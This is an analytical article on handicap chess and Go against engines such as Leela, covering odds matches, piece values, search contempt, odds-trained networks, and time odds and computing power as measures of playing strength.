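| Three grandmasters (against Komodo Dragon) | about 2500 | 15+10 | 7 of 21 | 2380 |
| Navara | 2688 (blitz) | 5+3 to 3+1 | 3 of 10 | 2540 |
| Lenderman | about 2500 | 15+10 | 15 of 18 | 2780 |
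| Liang | 2687 | 10+5 to 3+2 | 9.5 of 14 | 2820 |
| Benjamin | 2473 | 60+30 | 3.5 of 8 | 2430 |

These figures are imprecise. A rough 95% interval for the Benjamin match is 2260 to 2580. The matches also had different time limits, which is probably the main reason Leela performed so much worse against Benjamin than against Liang a month earlier.

In blitz, even the world's best players now lose heavily to engines that give them knight odds. Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world, scored half a point in nine games at 3+2 in January 2025. That May, Hikaru Nakamura won one game, drew two and lost 13 at the same time limit. He had planned to play three games but kept going in the hope of a second win. According to Kaufman's *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025), other players from the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the version Nakamura played, with no wins. Kaufman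 guessed that Nakamura would need a time limit of about 10+5 for an even match.

### Rook odds and the Jerusalem tournament

Kaufman also thought rook odds would suit Nakamura at 3+2. When Nakamura tried it a few weeks later, he lost 9.5–4.5, with two wins, five draws and seven losses. His score rose from 12.5% at knight odds to 32% at rook odds, a change of about 210 Elo points.

Part of that gain came from the first move rather than the rook. The side giving odds normally plays White, but Nakamura had White in eight of the 14 games. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* values the first move at about 100 Elo points in odds games, which would explain nearly 60 of the 210. Leela also had a faster graphics card this time, which made the gain smaller. Kaufman concludes that rook odds is a larger handicap than knight odds, but by less than many people had thought.

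The best evidence on rook odds in slow games comes from an event at the Jerusalem chess club on November 29, 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes two rounds at 90+30 between 19 players and the Leela bots. The players won money for draws as well as wins, so they had a reason to try for a draw when they couldn't win. They met in person, which ruled out cheating, and most played on real boards and entered their moves online. When one player entered a wrong move just before forcing a draw, the organisers gave him the draw.

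Leela played at blitz speed and handled up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card. In the first round, most players received an extra rook, and two lower-rated players received two extra knights. In the second round, first-round winners moved to knight odds and one loser moved to two-knight odds. Of the 38 games, 31 were at rook odds, and the 17 players in those games were rated from 1900 to 2463.

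Leela won 18 of the rook-odds games, drew eight and lost five, against an average rating of 2166. Its performance rating follows in four steps:

1. It scored 18 + 8 × 0.5 = 22 points out of 31, so p = 0.710.
2. The points it won per point lost were 22 / 9 = 2.44.
3. The rating difference was 400 × log10(2.44) = 155.
4. Its performance rating was 2166 + 155 = 2321.

An engine without a rook therefore played at the level of a FIDE master. Sampling error gives a 95% interval of roughly 2220 to 2460 for its rating.

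The estimate may also be too low. Twelve of the 17 players were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players' ratings tend to lag behind their strength. If the opponents were stronger than 2166, Leela was also stronger than estimated.

Leela also had a higher performance rating against stronger opponents. In 17 games against titled players it won nine, drew five and lost three, for a performance rating of 2417. Subtracting these from the total leaves 14 games against opponents with an average rating of about 2017. Leela scored 75% in those games, for a performance rating of about 2210. An engine playing at 2417 should have scored about 91%.

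Kaufman attributes the pattern to Leela's settings, which treat every opponent as good enough to score 50% at the given odds. If the opening goes badly, the engine often allows an early draw by repetition, which weaker players accept and stronger players decline. Underrated juniors could also produce the same pattern, and so could chance, since there were only 14 games.

The event report also compares the players' "accuracy", a score out of 100 that Lichess computes from how much each move reduces a player's winning chances. Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97%, while some players lost with 90% to 92%. The winners' scores are weaker evidence of near-perfect play than they seem, because a high accuracy is partly a result of winning. A player who starts a rook ahead and stays clearly winning gives up very little of their winning chances on any move.

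The humans who won mostly did so by simplifying into winning endgames. Leela won through complicated tactics that masters can usually see if they have enough time. It typically reduced the human's advantage gradually until one serious human error made the game close, and then won through further small errors.

The other handicaps produced too few games for firm estimates. Leela won both games at knight odds, one of them against the top-rated player, an international master. At two-knight odds it won one game, drew three and lost one, for a performance rating of 1743. One of the draws resulted from a computer crash, and counting it as a win would raise the rating to 1813. Three of the five games were against players aged 12 or 13, and Kaufman suspects that the break-even rating among established adults is closer to 2000.

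### Prizes for beating Leela without a queen

In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat the bot LeelaQueenForKnight over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. Leela started without its queen, and the human without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) says participants had to reveal their identity and have a Lichess blitz rating above 2500.

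The time limit was at first 3+0, with 2+1 or 1+2 as alternatives. After about 300 games the bot had scored over 86% against the strong players who tried, so Kaufman also allowed 3+1. International masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at 3+1. The grandmasters Hovhannes Gabuzyan and Keith Arkell failed at that limit, and Gabuzyan, Max Warmerdam and Jorden van Foreest failed at the faster ones, although van Foreest played only three games.

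Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is above 2700, won the prize. He had a losing record on his first day but finished 20–14. The international master Felix Xie had the next best result, 25–32. Across all the 3+1 games, the bot performed at about 2580 on the FIDE blitz scale and 2860 on the Lichess scale. Several players rated above those figures scored below 50%.

Xiong scored 59% in 34 games, with a 95% interval of about 42% to 75%, so his total does not prove that he is stronger than the bot at these odds. The format also favours lucky results. If we ignore draws, a player with a 45% chance in each game has about a 23% chance of winning a 30-game series, and a better than even chance of winning at least one of three. Many players made repeated attempts, so one of them was likely to win before long. The bot's performance over more than 400 games is better evidence of its strength than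 the result that ended the challenge.

Xiong said that practicing with many bullet games against Leela at full queen odds had also helped him. Draws were easy to get because Leela would usually allow a repetition while still far behind, but they did little to help anyone win the prize. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so even one extra second per move made a large difference.

In the thread *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington, 2026), the chess programmer Christopher Whittington objects that blitz and bullet games prove nothing because it is too easy to overlook something simple. He asks for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman replies that titled players will not play long games for small prizes, and that unknown amateurs would be more tempted to cheat. He adds that cheating is harder to detect in slower games. Kaufman agrees that the bot would perform several hundred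 points lower with long time limits.

Whittington's objection is fair if the aim is to compare chess understanding. A blitz result is still valid, but it measures only how large a handicap a human can overcome in blitz.

A second challenge began on March 21, 2026, with Leela starting without both knights at a time control of 3+0. Kaufman considers this a slightly larger handicap than queen for knight, but expected that winning would again take a player of about 2700. The prize goes to the first participant with an overall plus score that includes at least ten wins. This is easier than it looks because the number of games is not fixed, and a player exactly as strong as the bot is certain to get ahead eventually if they keep playing.

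### What each piece is worth

Beginners learn that a knight or bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. Kaufman considers these endgame values that do not apply to the starting position. His *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* gives his own values, measured in f-pawns (the f-pawn is the pawn in front of the king's bishop). The table combines them with his estimates of the rating a human needs to break even with Leela in classical games.

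| Missing piece | Textbook value | Kaufman's value at the start | Break-even rating, classical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | 3 | about 2600 |
| Bishop | 3 | 3.5 | no estimate |
| Rook | 5 | 4 or slightly more | about 2400 |
| Two knights | 6 | no estimate | about 2000 |
| Queen | 9 | 8 | no estimate |

The rook differs most from its textbook value. A knight can join the game on the first move, but a rook starts in a corner behind its own pawns and needs open lines, which appear only as pawns and pieces leave the board. An engine that starts without a rook therefore plays the opening at almost full strength. If it avoids exchanges, the human's extra rook may stay idle for a long time, and the human may lose something else before the rook becomes useful.

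The f-pawn helps protect the king, so losing it is probably worse than losing an average pawn, and using it as the unit would make every other piece look less valuable. But this can't explain why a rook is worth only 1.33 knights on Kaufman's scale and 1.67 in the textbooks, because the unit cancels out in the ratio.

The step from knight odds to rook odds is also about 200 rating points in Kaufman's rules of thumb for games where he gives the odds himself.

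The same material isn't always worth the same amount of Elo, though. On Leela Chess Zero's scale, a knight is worth 3 points, a rook 4.6, a pair of bishops 7 and a queen 9, with each point worth about 70 Elo. Going from knight odds to rook odds would then add only about 110 Elo, compared with Kaufman's 200. By the same rule, removing the human's knight in a queen-odds game should make a difference of 210 Elo, but the difference is more than 400 according to the same article that gives the rule.

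Kaufman's break-even rating of 2400 for rook odds is much better supported than his 2600 for knight odds. The rook-odds figure is higher than the Jerusalem performance of 2321 but close to the 2417 against titled players, and his explanation for the difference between those two results is plausible. For knight odds, Benjamin's match gave a rating of about 2430. The bot has improved since then, but the only later classical evidence Kaufman cites is a single win over an international master in Jerusalem. Kaufman also tunes the bots and writes their opening book, so he is not a neutral judge of their strength.

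If 2600 is right, a player rated 2800 would score about 76% against Leela at knight odds in classical games. The break-even handicap for the best humans would then be less than a knight with plenty of time, and at least a rook in blitz. Kaufman adds about 100 points to the required rating for a faster classical limit of 45+30, and another 100 for Fischer random, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions and so makes memorised openings useless.

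### A million casual games

By December 6, 2025, the Leela bots had played 1,002,197 games on Lichess. About 698,000 were at queen odds, 96,000 at rook odds and 89,000 at knight odds. LeelaPieceOdds, which can start without several pieces, played another 106,000, and LeelaQueenForKnight 14,000. Sampling error is negligible in a record this large, but the players chose when to play, which handicap to take and when to stop.

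*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorts the bot's games by handicap, time limit and the human's Lichess rating. Its author usually does slightly better against the bot than the data predict, and suspects that the results overstate Leela's strength because of how people play against it. A commenter adds that players may resign sooner than usual. Kaufman has described effects that lower Leela's results, such as cheating. In a 2024 post in *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, he also mentions players who repeat a successful opening.

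| What some players do | Effect on the record | Leela looks |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, or switch to a harder handicap, once they start winning | Players who do well at a handicap contribute fewer games to it | Stronger |
| Move as fast as the bot does | They make more mistakes than they would against a human | Stronger |
| Resign early, since the games are unrated and a rematch is always available | Some games that they could have saved count as losses | Stronger |
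| Choose their own handicap | Players who struggle choose larger handicaps than others with the same rating, and confident players choose smaller ones | Stronger at large handicaps, weaker at small ones |
| Repeat an opening that has already worked | The game becomes a memory test | Weaker |
| Get help from another engine | The human's moves are too good for their rating | Weaker |

Quitting distorts the record only because some players are better at odds chess than others with the same rating. Suppose one player would score 60% against the bot and another, equally rated, would score 20%, for an average of 40%. If the first gets bored and quits after 10 games and the second plays 40, together they score 14 points in 50 games, or 28%. Weighting each player equally, instead of each game, would give 40% again. The problem does occur in these data, where one user who played more than a thousand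 games caused a visible spike in one of the graphs.

Handicaps are harder to correct for when players choose them. Mori's method for the Go games on KGS requires a server that sets the handicap by a fixed rule, so it would not work for Lichess games, where players can choose any handicap.

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* estimates Leela's rating at each handicap by fitting a curve to the results and finding the human rating at which the curve crosses 50%. Its guess is that these ratings are a couple of hundred points too high. At the smaller handicaps, too few highly rated players took part, so the curve reached 50% only by extrapolation.

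One comparison between online blitz and a match fits that guess. In early 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* used about 140 blitz games to estimate that Leela without a knight played at about 2700 on the FIDE scale. A few weeks later, Leela performed at about 2540 against a well-prepared Navara, despite running on more powerful hardware. The 160-point drop has the expected direction and size, but it could easily be chance in a ten-game match.

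Very one-sided results are another source of error. In autumn 2024, an improved knight-odds bot won 164 games, drew five and lost none against Lichess players rated above 2400 at 3+2 or slower. In *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, Kaufman calculated a performance rating of almost 3300 on the Lichess scale, far above Magnus Carlsen's blitz rating there. If two of the 164 wins had been losses, the figure would have been about 100 points lower. Kaufman called it risky to conclude from these games that the bot would beat Carlsen, though he would have bet on it.

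Even an unbiased online rating might not predict how a top player would do, because odds chess rewards somewhat different skills from ordinary chess. Kaufman suggested that Carlsen would be an even match for Leela at queen odds with one minute each. Blass replied that the best player in normal chess is not necessarily the best in bullet games at huge odds, where mouse speed matters, and that someone rated 2600 might do better than Carlsen.

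## How programs learn to play from a losing position

An engine that beats every human in even games can still play badly when it gives odds. Leela improved at odds games between 2023 and 2025 largely through methods that correct this weakness, and those methods also change what a break-even handicap measures.

### Why strong engines give odds badly

Leela and KataGo follow the design of AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself. They select moves by their estimated results. When an engine starts far behind, its estimated chance of winning is close to zero after every move, so the differences between moves can be smaller than the errors in the estimates. Jane Street, a trading firm that reported on KataGo's early development on its blog, writes that AlphaZero-style programs then "lose any idea of how to play".

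Searching further doesn't help. At each position in its search, the engine next tries the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average result of the positions it has already examined after that move, and U is a bonus for moves that it has not tried much:

U = c × P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the network's initial estimate of how promising the move is, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all moves, and c is a constant. The bonus shrinks as n grows, so in the long run the choice of move depends on Q.

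The engine chooses the opponent's replies by the same rule, with Q calculated from the opponent's side. If one reply refutes a trap, the search keeps returning to that reply, and the trap's estimated value falls towards its value against a perfect opponent. The engine then rates a trap that would catch most grandmasters no higher than a move that loses slowly.

*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a post on Lichess, compares playing from a losing position with rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random can't be exploited, but wins only as often as they lose, even against somebody who always throws rock. Always throwing paper beats that opponent, but the opponent may notice and switch to scissors. An ordinary engine plays the safe strategy, which doesn't help a side that is already losing.

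### An amateur against Stockfish

A popular handicap experiment used an engine with none of the remedies. The blogger titotal played Stockfish 14 at Lichess's highest level, with one second of computing per move, and described the games in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, which also appeared on the forum LessWrong. titotal had Lichess ratings of 1200 in blitz and 1600 in rapid.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's results | titotal's estimated win rate |
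|---|---|---|
| Queen | 9 wins, 1 loss | 90% |
| Two bishops | 2 wins, 2 losses | 50% |
| Rook | About 20 games before the first draw, 30 more before the first win | 2% |
| Knight | Lost every game | no estimate |

An amateur given an extra queen can beat Stockfish by avoiding blunders and trading pieces at every opportunity. The writer titotal cited this result against the argument about AI risk that a weaker side cannot expect to beat a more intelligent one. But titotal also suspected that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish when giving an amateur rook odds, by setting traps that the amateur would find difficult.

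### Contempt

Leela's network estimates the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss in each position. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) introduced a setting that adjusts these probabilities for the strength of the players. The user enters a rating and the size of Leela's advantage over the opponent. Sadler, in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, describes this as telling Leela that its opponent is rated, say, 400 points lower and asking for the best winning chances against such a player.

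Against a weaker opponent, a dull endgame is still a draw, but a tense position with the same average score becomes more promising because the opponent will probably make a mistake. Leela's contempt setting, which assumes a rating advantage over the opponent, therefore makes the program less likely to exchange pieces. For knight odds, the developers first suggested setting this advantage to 250 points, but by early 2024 the Lichess bot used 450.

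Contempt changes how the engine evaluates positions but not P, the network's first guess about moves. The developers therefore advised searching at least 10,000 positions per move. Contempt also can't make up for a network's lack of experience with missing pieces. Leela played reasonably without a rook and a knight but badly without both bishops, although the bishops are worth slightly less on its developers' scale (7 points against 7.6). According to Leela Chess Zero, the network seemed to evaluate positions as if the bishops were still there, and so overlooked weaknesses among its pawns.

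### Networks trained on lopsided games

The developers next trained networks on odds games. They start with a strong Leela network and have it play a piece down against a network that imitates humans. One such opponent is Maia, which learned from human games on Lichess. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reports that Maia predicts the exact human move up to 53% of the time, compared with about 43% for Leela and 38% for Stockfish.

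The two sides never swap colours. Kolby McGowan, one of the developers, explains in Kaufman's thread on the bots' first million games that the network therefore learns odds play for one colour and human play for the other. It can then look for moves people are likely to answer badly. Training took about 100,000 games at first and later 400,000 or more. Kaufman thinks starting from scratch would take millions of games but might produce even stronger networks.

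The resulting network is specialised for queen odds. Its documentation, notune's *LeelaQueenOdds*, warns that the network rates the starting position without its queen as completely equal and is unlikely to work for normal chess. That rating is a sensible forecast against human-like opponents but a hopeless judgement of the position.

The queen-odds network is also specialised by colour, since it trained only as White. Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, cites a survey of its games at 3+2 in which the break-even rating was 160 points lower when Leela had Black. The developers estimate that moving first is worth about 100 points in odds chess, so perhaps 60 points come from its lack of training as Black.

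Kaufman says the networks trained for odds play were much stronger than Leela with contempt alone, but the direct measurements are rough. When LeelaQueenOdds received its update in November 2024, one regular opponent went from scoring about 60% to a losing record. From that one player's results, Kaufman calculated a gain of 110 Elo points. He guessed that the true gain was about 150, since the player was probably also improving with practice. The gap between Komodo Dragon and the new Leela at knight odds was much larger, at roughly 400 points, but it also reflects the difference between two engines.

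Training for one handicap partly carries over to others. A network trained at rook odds was not much stronger at that handicap than the knight-odds network, though Kaufman expected the new network to accept fewer draws. In *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded*, Kaufman reports that a later rook-odds network replaced the queen-odds network for handicaps such as two knights or two rooks, and gained about 100 points there.

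### Search contempt

Even with a network trained on human-like play, the bots searched as if the opponent would find the best reply. Joshi (2025) reports in *Search-contempt* that more search therefore improved their play only up to a point, after which they began to play like ordinary engines. The best limit was around 800 positions per move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds.

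Joshi's remedy is to let the engine think deeply about its own moves while keeping the imagined opponent shallow:

1. At positions where the engine is to move, the search works as usual.
2. At positions where the opponent is to move, it works as usual until it has made a fixed number of visits, for example 40.
3. It then freezes the shares of those visits that went to each reply.
4. On every later visit, it picks the opponent's reply at random according to the frozen shares, however bad that reply turns out to be.

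Suppose an engine can set a trap that wins 60% of the time if the opponent makes the natural-looking reply, but always loses if the opponent finds a hidden refutation. If 30 of the first 40 search visits go to the natural reply, search contempt keeps the trap's value at about 0.75 × 60% = 45%. Ordinary search would shift its visits to the refutation until the trap's value was close to zero, and would then choose a dull move with a 5% chance of winning.

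Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With each method at its best, the rate rises from 35% to 82%, a gain of about 370 Elo points if the percentages are treated as scores. The gain against humans online was smaller, about 150 points according to Joshi and 200 according to notune. Evidently, much of the improvement against one fixed opponent does not carry over to people.

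Kaufman estimates that a limit of 40 visits makes a fair opponent at queen odds. He says that to win from so far behind, the engine has to assume rather weak replies, and that this probably explains its occasional one-move blunders. Later versions use part of the search for ordinary play to catch such mistakes. McGowan says the search still eventually refutes the engine's own tricks.

### What happened to the queen-odds estimate

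titotal's 90% at queen odds implies that Stockfish without a queen played at about 1220 on the Lichess rapid scale. Ten games leave a 95% interval of roughly 560 to 1560, and titotal doesn't mention a clock, which would have made the games harder.

| Engine without its queen | Break-even Lichess rating |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | about 1220 (rapid) |
| Leela with contempt, early 2024 | about 1800 (rapid) |
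| Leela with an odds-trained network, December 2024 | 2000 to 2700, depending on the time limit |
| The same with search contempt, spring 2025 | 2767 as White, 2607 as Black (3+2 blitz) |

The last row is not comparable with the first two because fast games favour the engine. But even if the break-even rating were 2000, a player rated 1600 would score about 9%, almost the reverse of titotal's result. The experiment measured how well Stockfish gives odds, and its result greatly understates what an engine can do without a queen.

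titotal's broader point, that a large enough material advantage beats any level of skill, is still true of chess. The amount is just larger. Leela's developers added handicaps beyond a queen, such as a queen and both rooks, because many players were still losing at queen odds.

### Counting points in Go

In Go, a losing engine can try to lose by less, which keeps it close enough to benefit from an opponent's mistake. KataGo aims mainly to win and secondarily for a better score. Jane Street credits this for KataGo's popularity as an opponent in handicap games.

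Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, built the score into the estimate of winning chances. For each position, their network estimates α, the expected lead in points, and β, how certain that lead is. The chance of winning with x bonus points is then

1 / (1 + e^(−β(α + x)))

With β = 0.5, a player who is 12 points behind has a 0.25% chance of winning. A mistake that loses another point reduces this to 0.15%, a difference that is easy to miss. With 12 imaginary bonus points, the same mistake reduces the chance from 50% to 38%. SAI can include such bonus points when it compares moves. The setting λ controls how many, from none at λ = 0 to enough to make the game even at λ = 1.

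To train the network, the researchers took positions from the middle of games and changed the komi to give both sides an equal chance of winning. They tested three strong networks on a 9x9 board against themselves and three weaker networks. The table gives the strong networks' average win rate as the komi moved against them.

| Points against the strong network | Against itself | Slightly weaker | Weaker | Weakest |
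|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 72% | 81% | 97% |
| 2 | 23% | 53% | 84% | 94% |
| 4 | 15% | 24% | 74% | 84% |
| 6 | 6% | 8% | 51% | 64% |
| 8 | 2% | 2% | 6% | 16% |

Interpolation gives break-even handicaps of about 2, 6 and 6.5 points against the three weaker opponents. The Elo gaps in even games are about 160, 250 and 600. The last two opponents are about 350 Elo apart, but their break-even handicaps differ by only about half a point, so on this small board a handicap in points is not just the Elo gap in different units.

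The researchers also tried handicap stones against the weakest network. Games were about even when White received only half a point of komi, and also when Black had two stones and White received 10.5 points. The extra stone was therefore worth about 10 points, compared with about 14 on a full-sized board. When Black had two stones and White received half a point, the strong networks won only one game.

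The imaginary bonus points helped only in some desperate positions. With two stones against them and 6.5 points of komi, two of the three strong networks normally won less than 5% of their games. Setting λ to 0.5 raised their win rates to 12% and 22.5%. The third network did not improve, a λ of 1 was no better than 0.5, and results at smaller handicaps were inconsistent.

SAI also played five games against Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of roughly professional strength. Oh's handicap started at zero and grew by two points after each SAI win. SAI won at 0, 2 and 4 points, then lost one game and won one at 6. It won the even game by only 2.5 points, so the final margin again understated the gap in strength.

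### Training KataGo with unequal search

KataGo also has a counterpart to odds training in chess, a setting called playout doubling advantage. In *KataGo new run*, lightvector, the program's developer, explains that in a small share of the training games, one side gets up to eight times as many playouts as the other but starts with a handicap in stones or komi. The network receives an extra input indicating which side it is playing.

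The side with more search learns to complicate the game, because its opponent makes more mistakes in messy positions. The other side learns to play safely. Both use the same network, which soon learns to counter any trick that works too well. When KataGo later plays a handicap game, the user sets the input to mark White as the stronger side. White then prefers positions from which a deeper searcher would beat a shallower one, although neither side's search is reduced.

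The change was immediately visible at high handicaps, where the new version no longer began by invading all four corners, which lightvector suspects had made the game too simple for the weaker side. The organisers left this setting off in Shin Jin-seo's match.

The weaker side in this training is still a strong program playing as well as it can. KataGo therefore learns what is hard for a player who reads less deeply. This overlaps with what is hard for humans, but KataGo does not learn from human games which mistakes people typically make. Leela's odds networks do, which may be one reason they give such large handicaps.

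### Even-game strength and handicap skill

A break-even handicap measures both general playing strength and skill at exploiting a particular kind of opponent. The two can move in opposite directions. Searching 20,000 positions instead of 800 makes an engine stronger in even games, but in Joshi's figures for ordinary search, it lowered the win rate at queen odds from 35% to 25%.

Something similar happened in Go, where the program that won more often won by smaller margins. Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo's self-taught successor, won all 200 of its games as White against SAI's weakest network. SAI's strongest network, set to maximise points, won 194 of 200. Two strong amateurs then scored 20 of each program's wins without being told which program had played. They found that Leela Zero had won by 6.3 points on average and SAI by 16.

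The break-even handicap can therefore rise by hundreds of Elo points without the engine getting any better at normal chess. Most of Leela's improvement at queen odds should not count as progress in even games. For the same reason, the handicap an engine can give without special training is only a lower bound on what an engine of its strength could give with it. The bound can be very loose, as it was for Stockfish.

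Training also affects comparisons between handicaps. Leela's developers report that it does much better without its queen than without both rooks, although they value a queen and two rooks about equally. They add that this may change once somebody trains a network for two-rook odds, so the difference partly reflects which handicap has received more training.

One reply is that exploiting the weaknesses of real opponents is part of strength. No human plays perfectly, and masters who give odds to students have always used what they know about those students' weaknesses. Crediting the master for this but not the program would be strange. In a lost position, one losing move can be better than another only against an opponent who makes mistakes, so there is no other standard for comparing them.

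Joshi also argues that search contempt should help against any opponent that makes mistakes, including the best engines. The evidence for even games is limited. In 100 games of normal chess, search contempt beat ordinary search by about 70 Elo points, with a 95% interval of roughly 20 to 120. But the ordinary engine was choosing some of its moves at random, as it does to vary its training games, so the result does not show that search contempt would beat an ordinary engine at full strength.

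If a handicap match is meant to measure how large a disadvantage a program can overcome against people, its skill at setting traps for them should count toward the result. But that result poorly predicts how the program would do against other engines, or against people who have learned its habits. Testers who want to know whether a program has become stronger in general also need games against other programs without a handicap.

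## Time odds and computing power as units of strength

When testers handicap a program by limiting its time or computing power, the game still starts from a normal position, so the program needs no special training. But the same multiple of time can be worth very different amounts of Elo. Doubling the search gained one chess engine 300 points at very high speed, but gained another fewer than 20.

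### What extra time is worth to a human

The most direct evidence on human thinking time comes from Leela's games without a rook, which Leela Chess Zero compares at two speeds.

| | Blitz | Classical |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | mostly 3+2 | 90+30 |
| Opponents | Grandmasters from the world's top 50 | Players at the Jerusalem event |
| Average rating | 2714 | 2166 |
| Leela's wins, draws and losses | 39, 11, 9 | 18, 8, 5 |
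| Leela's performance rating | 2909 | 2321 |

Leela moved at blitz speed in Jerusalem too, so most of the 588-point drop should come from the humans' extra time. Kaufman concludes that strong humans play about 600 Elo points better at 90+30 than at 3+2. In a 60-move game, 90+30 gives each player two hours and 3+2 gives five minutes. That is 24 times as much time, or about four and a half doublings, each worth nearly 130 points.

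The usual estimate for ordinary chess is about 500 points, and Kaufman suggests that odds games widen the difference. This would make sense because a player who starts a rook ahead mainly has to avoid serious mistakes, and time helps with that. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a serious mistake is 2% per move in blitz and 0.5% in a slow game. The player would then get through 50 moves without one 36% of the time in blitz and 78% in the slow game. Giving the engine more time as well would not cancel the effect. The side with the extra rook wins with perfect play, so a longer search would show more clearly that every engine move loses.

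There are too few games to confirm the extra 100 points, though. With 59 games at one speed and 31 at the other, a rough 95% interval for the difference is 440 to 740 points.

The opponents also differed greatly, since the blitz players were elite grandmasters and the Jerusalem players were mostly young, probably underrated and playing for prize money. If the Jerusalem players were 100 points stronger than their ratings, Leela's classical performance would rise by the same amount and the gap would shrink to about 490. Counting only the titled players in Jerusalem, against whom Leela performed at 2417, gives almost the same gap.

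A better comparison would use the same people at both speeds. Awonder Liang's knight-odds match comes close, since he scored 2.5 points in the four slower games and 2 in the ten at 3+2. The difference is about 330 rating points, but four games are far too few to rely on.

### How much a doubling brings an engine

Engines are much better subjects for this kind of test because a tester can play thousands of games between two copies of one program and change only the time.

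In an early example, *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos matched Houdini 3, a leading engine of the early 2010s, against a copy that searched twice as many positions per move. With 4,000 positions against 2,000, the copy that searched more was 303 Elo points stronger. The advantage fell steadily over twelve such matches, to 78 points with 8.2 million positions against 4.1 million, while the share of draws rose from 16% to 64%. The first matches had 5,000 games each and the last ones 1,000. Altogether, searching about 4,000 times as many positions added almost 2,000 points.

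Laskos found a rule of thumb for the gain from a doubling:

gain ≈ 18,100 / (ln N)²

The formula fits best if N is the number of positions the weaker side searches per move. At a billion positions, it predicts a gain of about 42 points.

Komodo also gained less from each successive doubling of its time. In results that forum members discuss in *Doubling of time control*, it played against itself, starting from 10 seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move. Eight successive doublings added 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 rating points. According to a curve that one member fitted to these figures, Komodo loses about 320 points when it goes from a classical time limit to a three-minute game. The usual estimate for humans is a loss of about 500 points.

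The gain depends on the engine as well as on the time. In October 2021, rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* reported tests of 11 engines, each playing against a copy of itself that had half the time. The table shows the results for five of the engines.

| Engine | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds per move | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | Draws in the slowest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | +38 | +35 | +15 | +24 | 89% |
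| Komodo Dragon 2.5 | 3650 | +52 | +43 | +35 | +24 | 92% |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | +88 | +81 | +74 | +54 | 76% |
| Clover 2.4 | 3200 | +112 | +98 | +87 | +64 | 69% |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | +121 | +114 | +124 | +112 | 44% |

Fruit, the weakest engine in the table, gained about as much from each doubling as humans did in Kaufman's comparison. Stockfish 14 gained about a quarter as much. Its rise from 15 to 24 points in the last column is probably chance, since that match had only 250 games, judging by the totals.

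Stockfish 11, released just before the program began evaluating positions with a neural network, gained at least twice as much from each doubling as Stockfish 14. The newer engine probably needs less search because its evaluation is better.

If every doubling of computing power added the same number of rating points, each further gain of that size would take twice as much computing power as the last. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) finds this relationship between computing power and results in several fields, including chess, Go and weather prediction. At the top of computer chess, each doubling adds fewer points than the one before.

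### Draws and the newest Stockfish

Some of the decline comes from the way Elo treats draws. Stockfish's developers give the example of an engine that beats another with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, which they call a convincing win. The score is only 58.5%, or 60 Elo points. Without the draws, the 19–2 result would correspond to about 390. Top engines now draw nearly all their games from balanced openings, so an engine given more time can find clearly better moves and still gain few points.

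Testers can lower the draw rate by starting from positions that favour one side and having each engine play both sides. This raises the measured Elo differences, so a figure for "Elo per doubling" means little unless it comes with the openings used. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo points in tests against Stockfish 17 and won four times as many pairs of games as it lost.

The gap between those two versions is smaller on the rating lists of the Computer Chess Index (2026), at 10 to 31 points. The same lists, from March 2026, also show how the gap between an old engine and a new one changes with time:

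| Time for the game, plus increment | Stockfish 11 | Stockfish 18 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds + 0.08 | 3158 | 3553 | 395 |
| 60 seconds + 0.6 | 3383 | 3627 | 244 |
| 144 seconds + 1.12 | 3440 | 3665 | 225 |

Each row is a separate rating list in which every engine has the same time, so these are not time-odds results, and ratings in different rows can't be subtracted from each other. The differences within each row are still informative, and they narrow mostly between 8 seconds and a minute.

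Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, estimates that doubling the speed used to gain an engine about 70 points but gains today's top engines "almost 0". Another forum member replied that this cannot be literally true at every speed. If it were, one could halve the time repeatedly without weakening the engine. Near-zero gains are plausible only where the engine already has enough time to play almost perfectly.

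### From time odds to a compute multiple

If one program needs more time than another to play equally well, the ratio measures the gap between them. This is the compute multiple, and a tester can find it as follows:

1. Choose a reference model and keep its software fixed.
2. Run the program being measured at its normal settings.
3. Raise the reference model's search until it scores 50%, or train versions of it with more computing power until one does.
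4. Divide the computing power that the reference model needed by the amount it, or the other program, normally uses, and say which.

In the last step, dividing by the reference model's own normal budget shows how much that budget has to grow, while dividing by the other program's budget shows how much more efficiently that program uses its computing power. The two results are equal when both start with the same budget.

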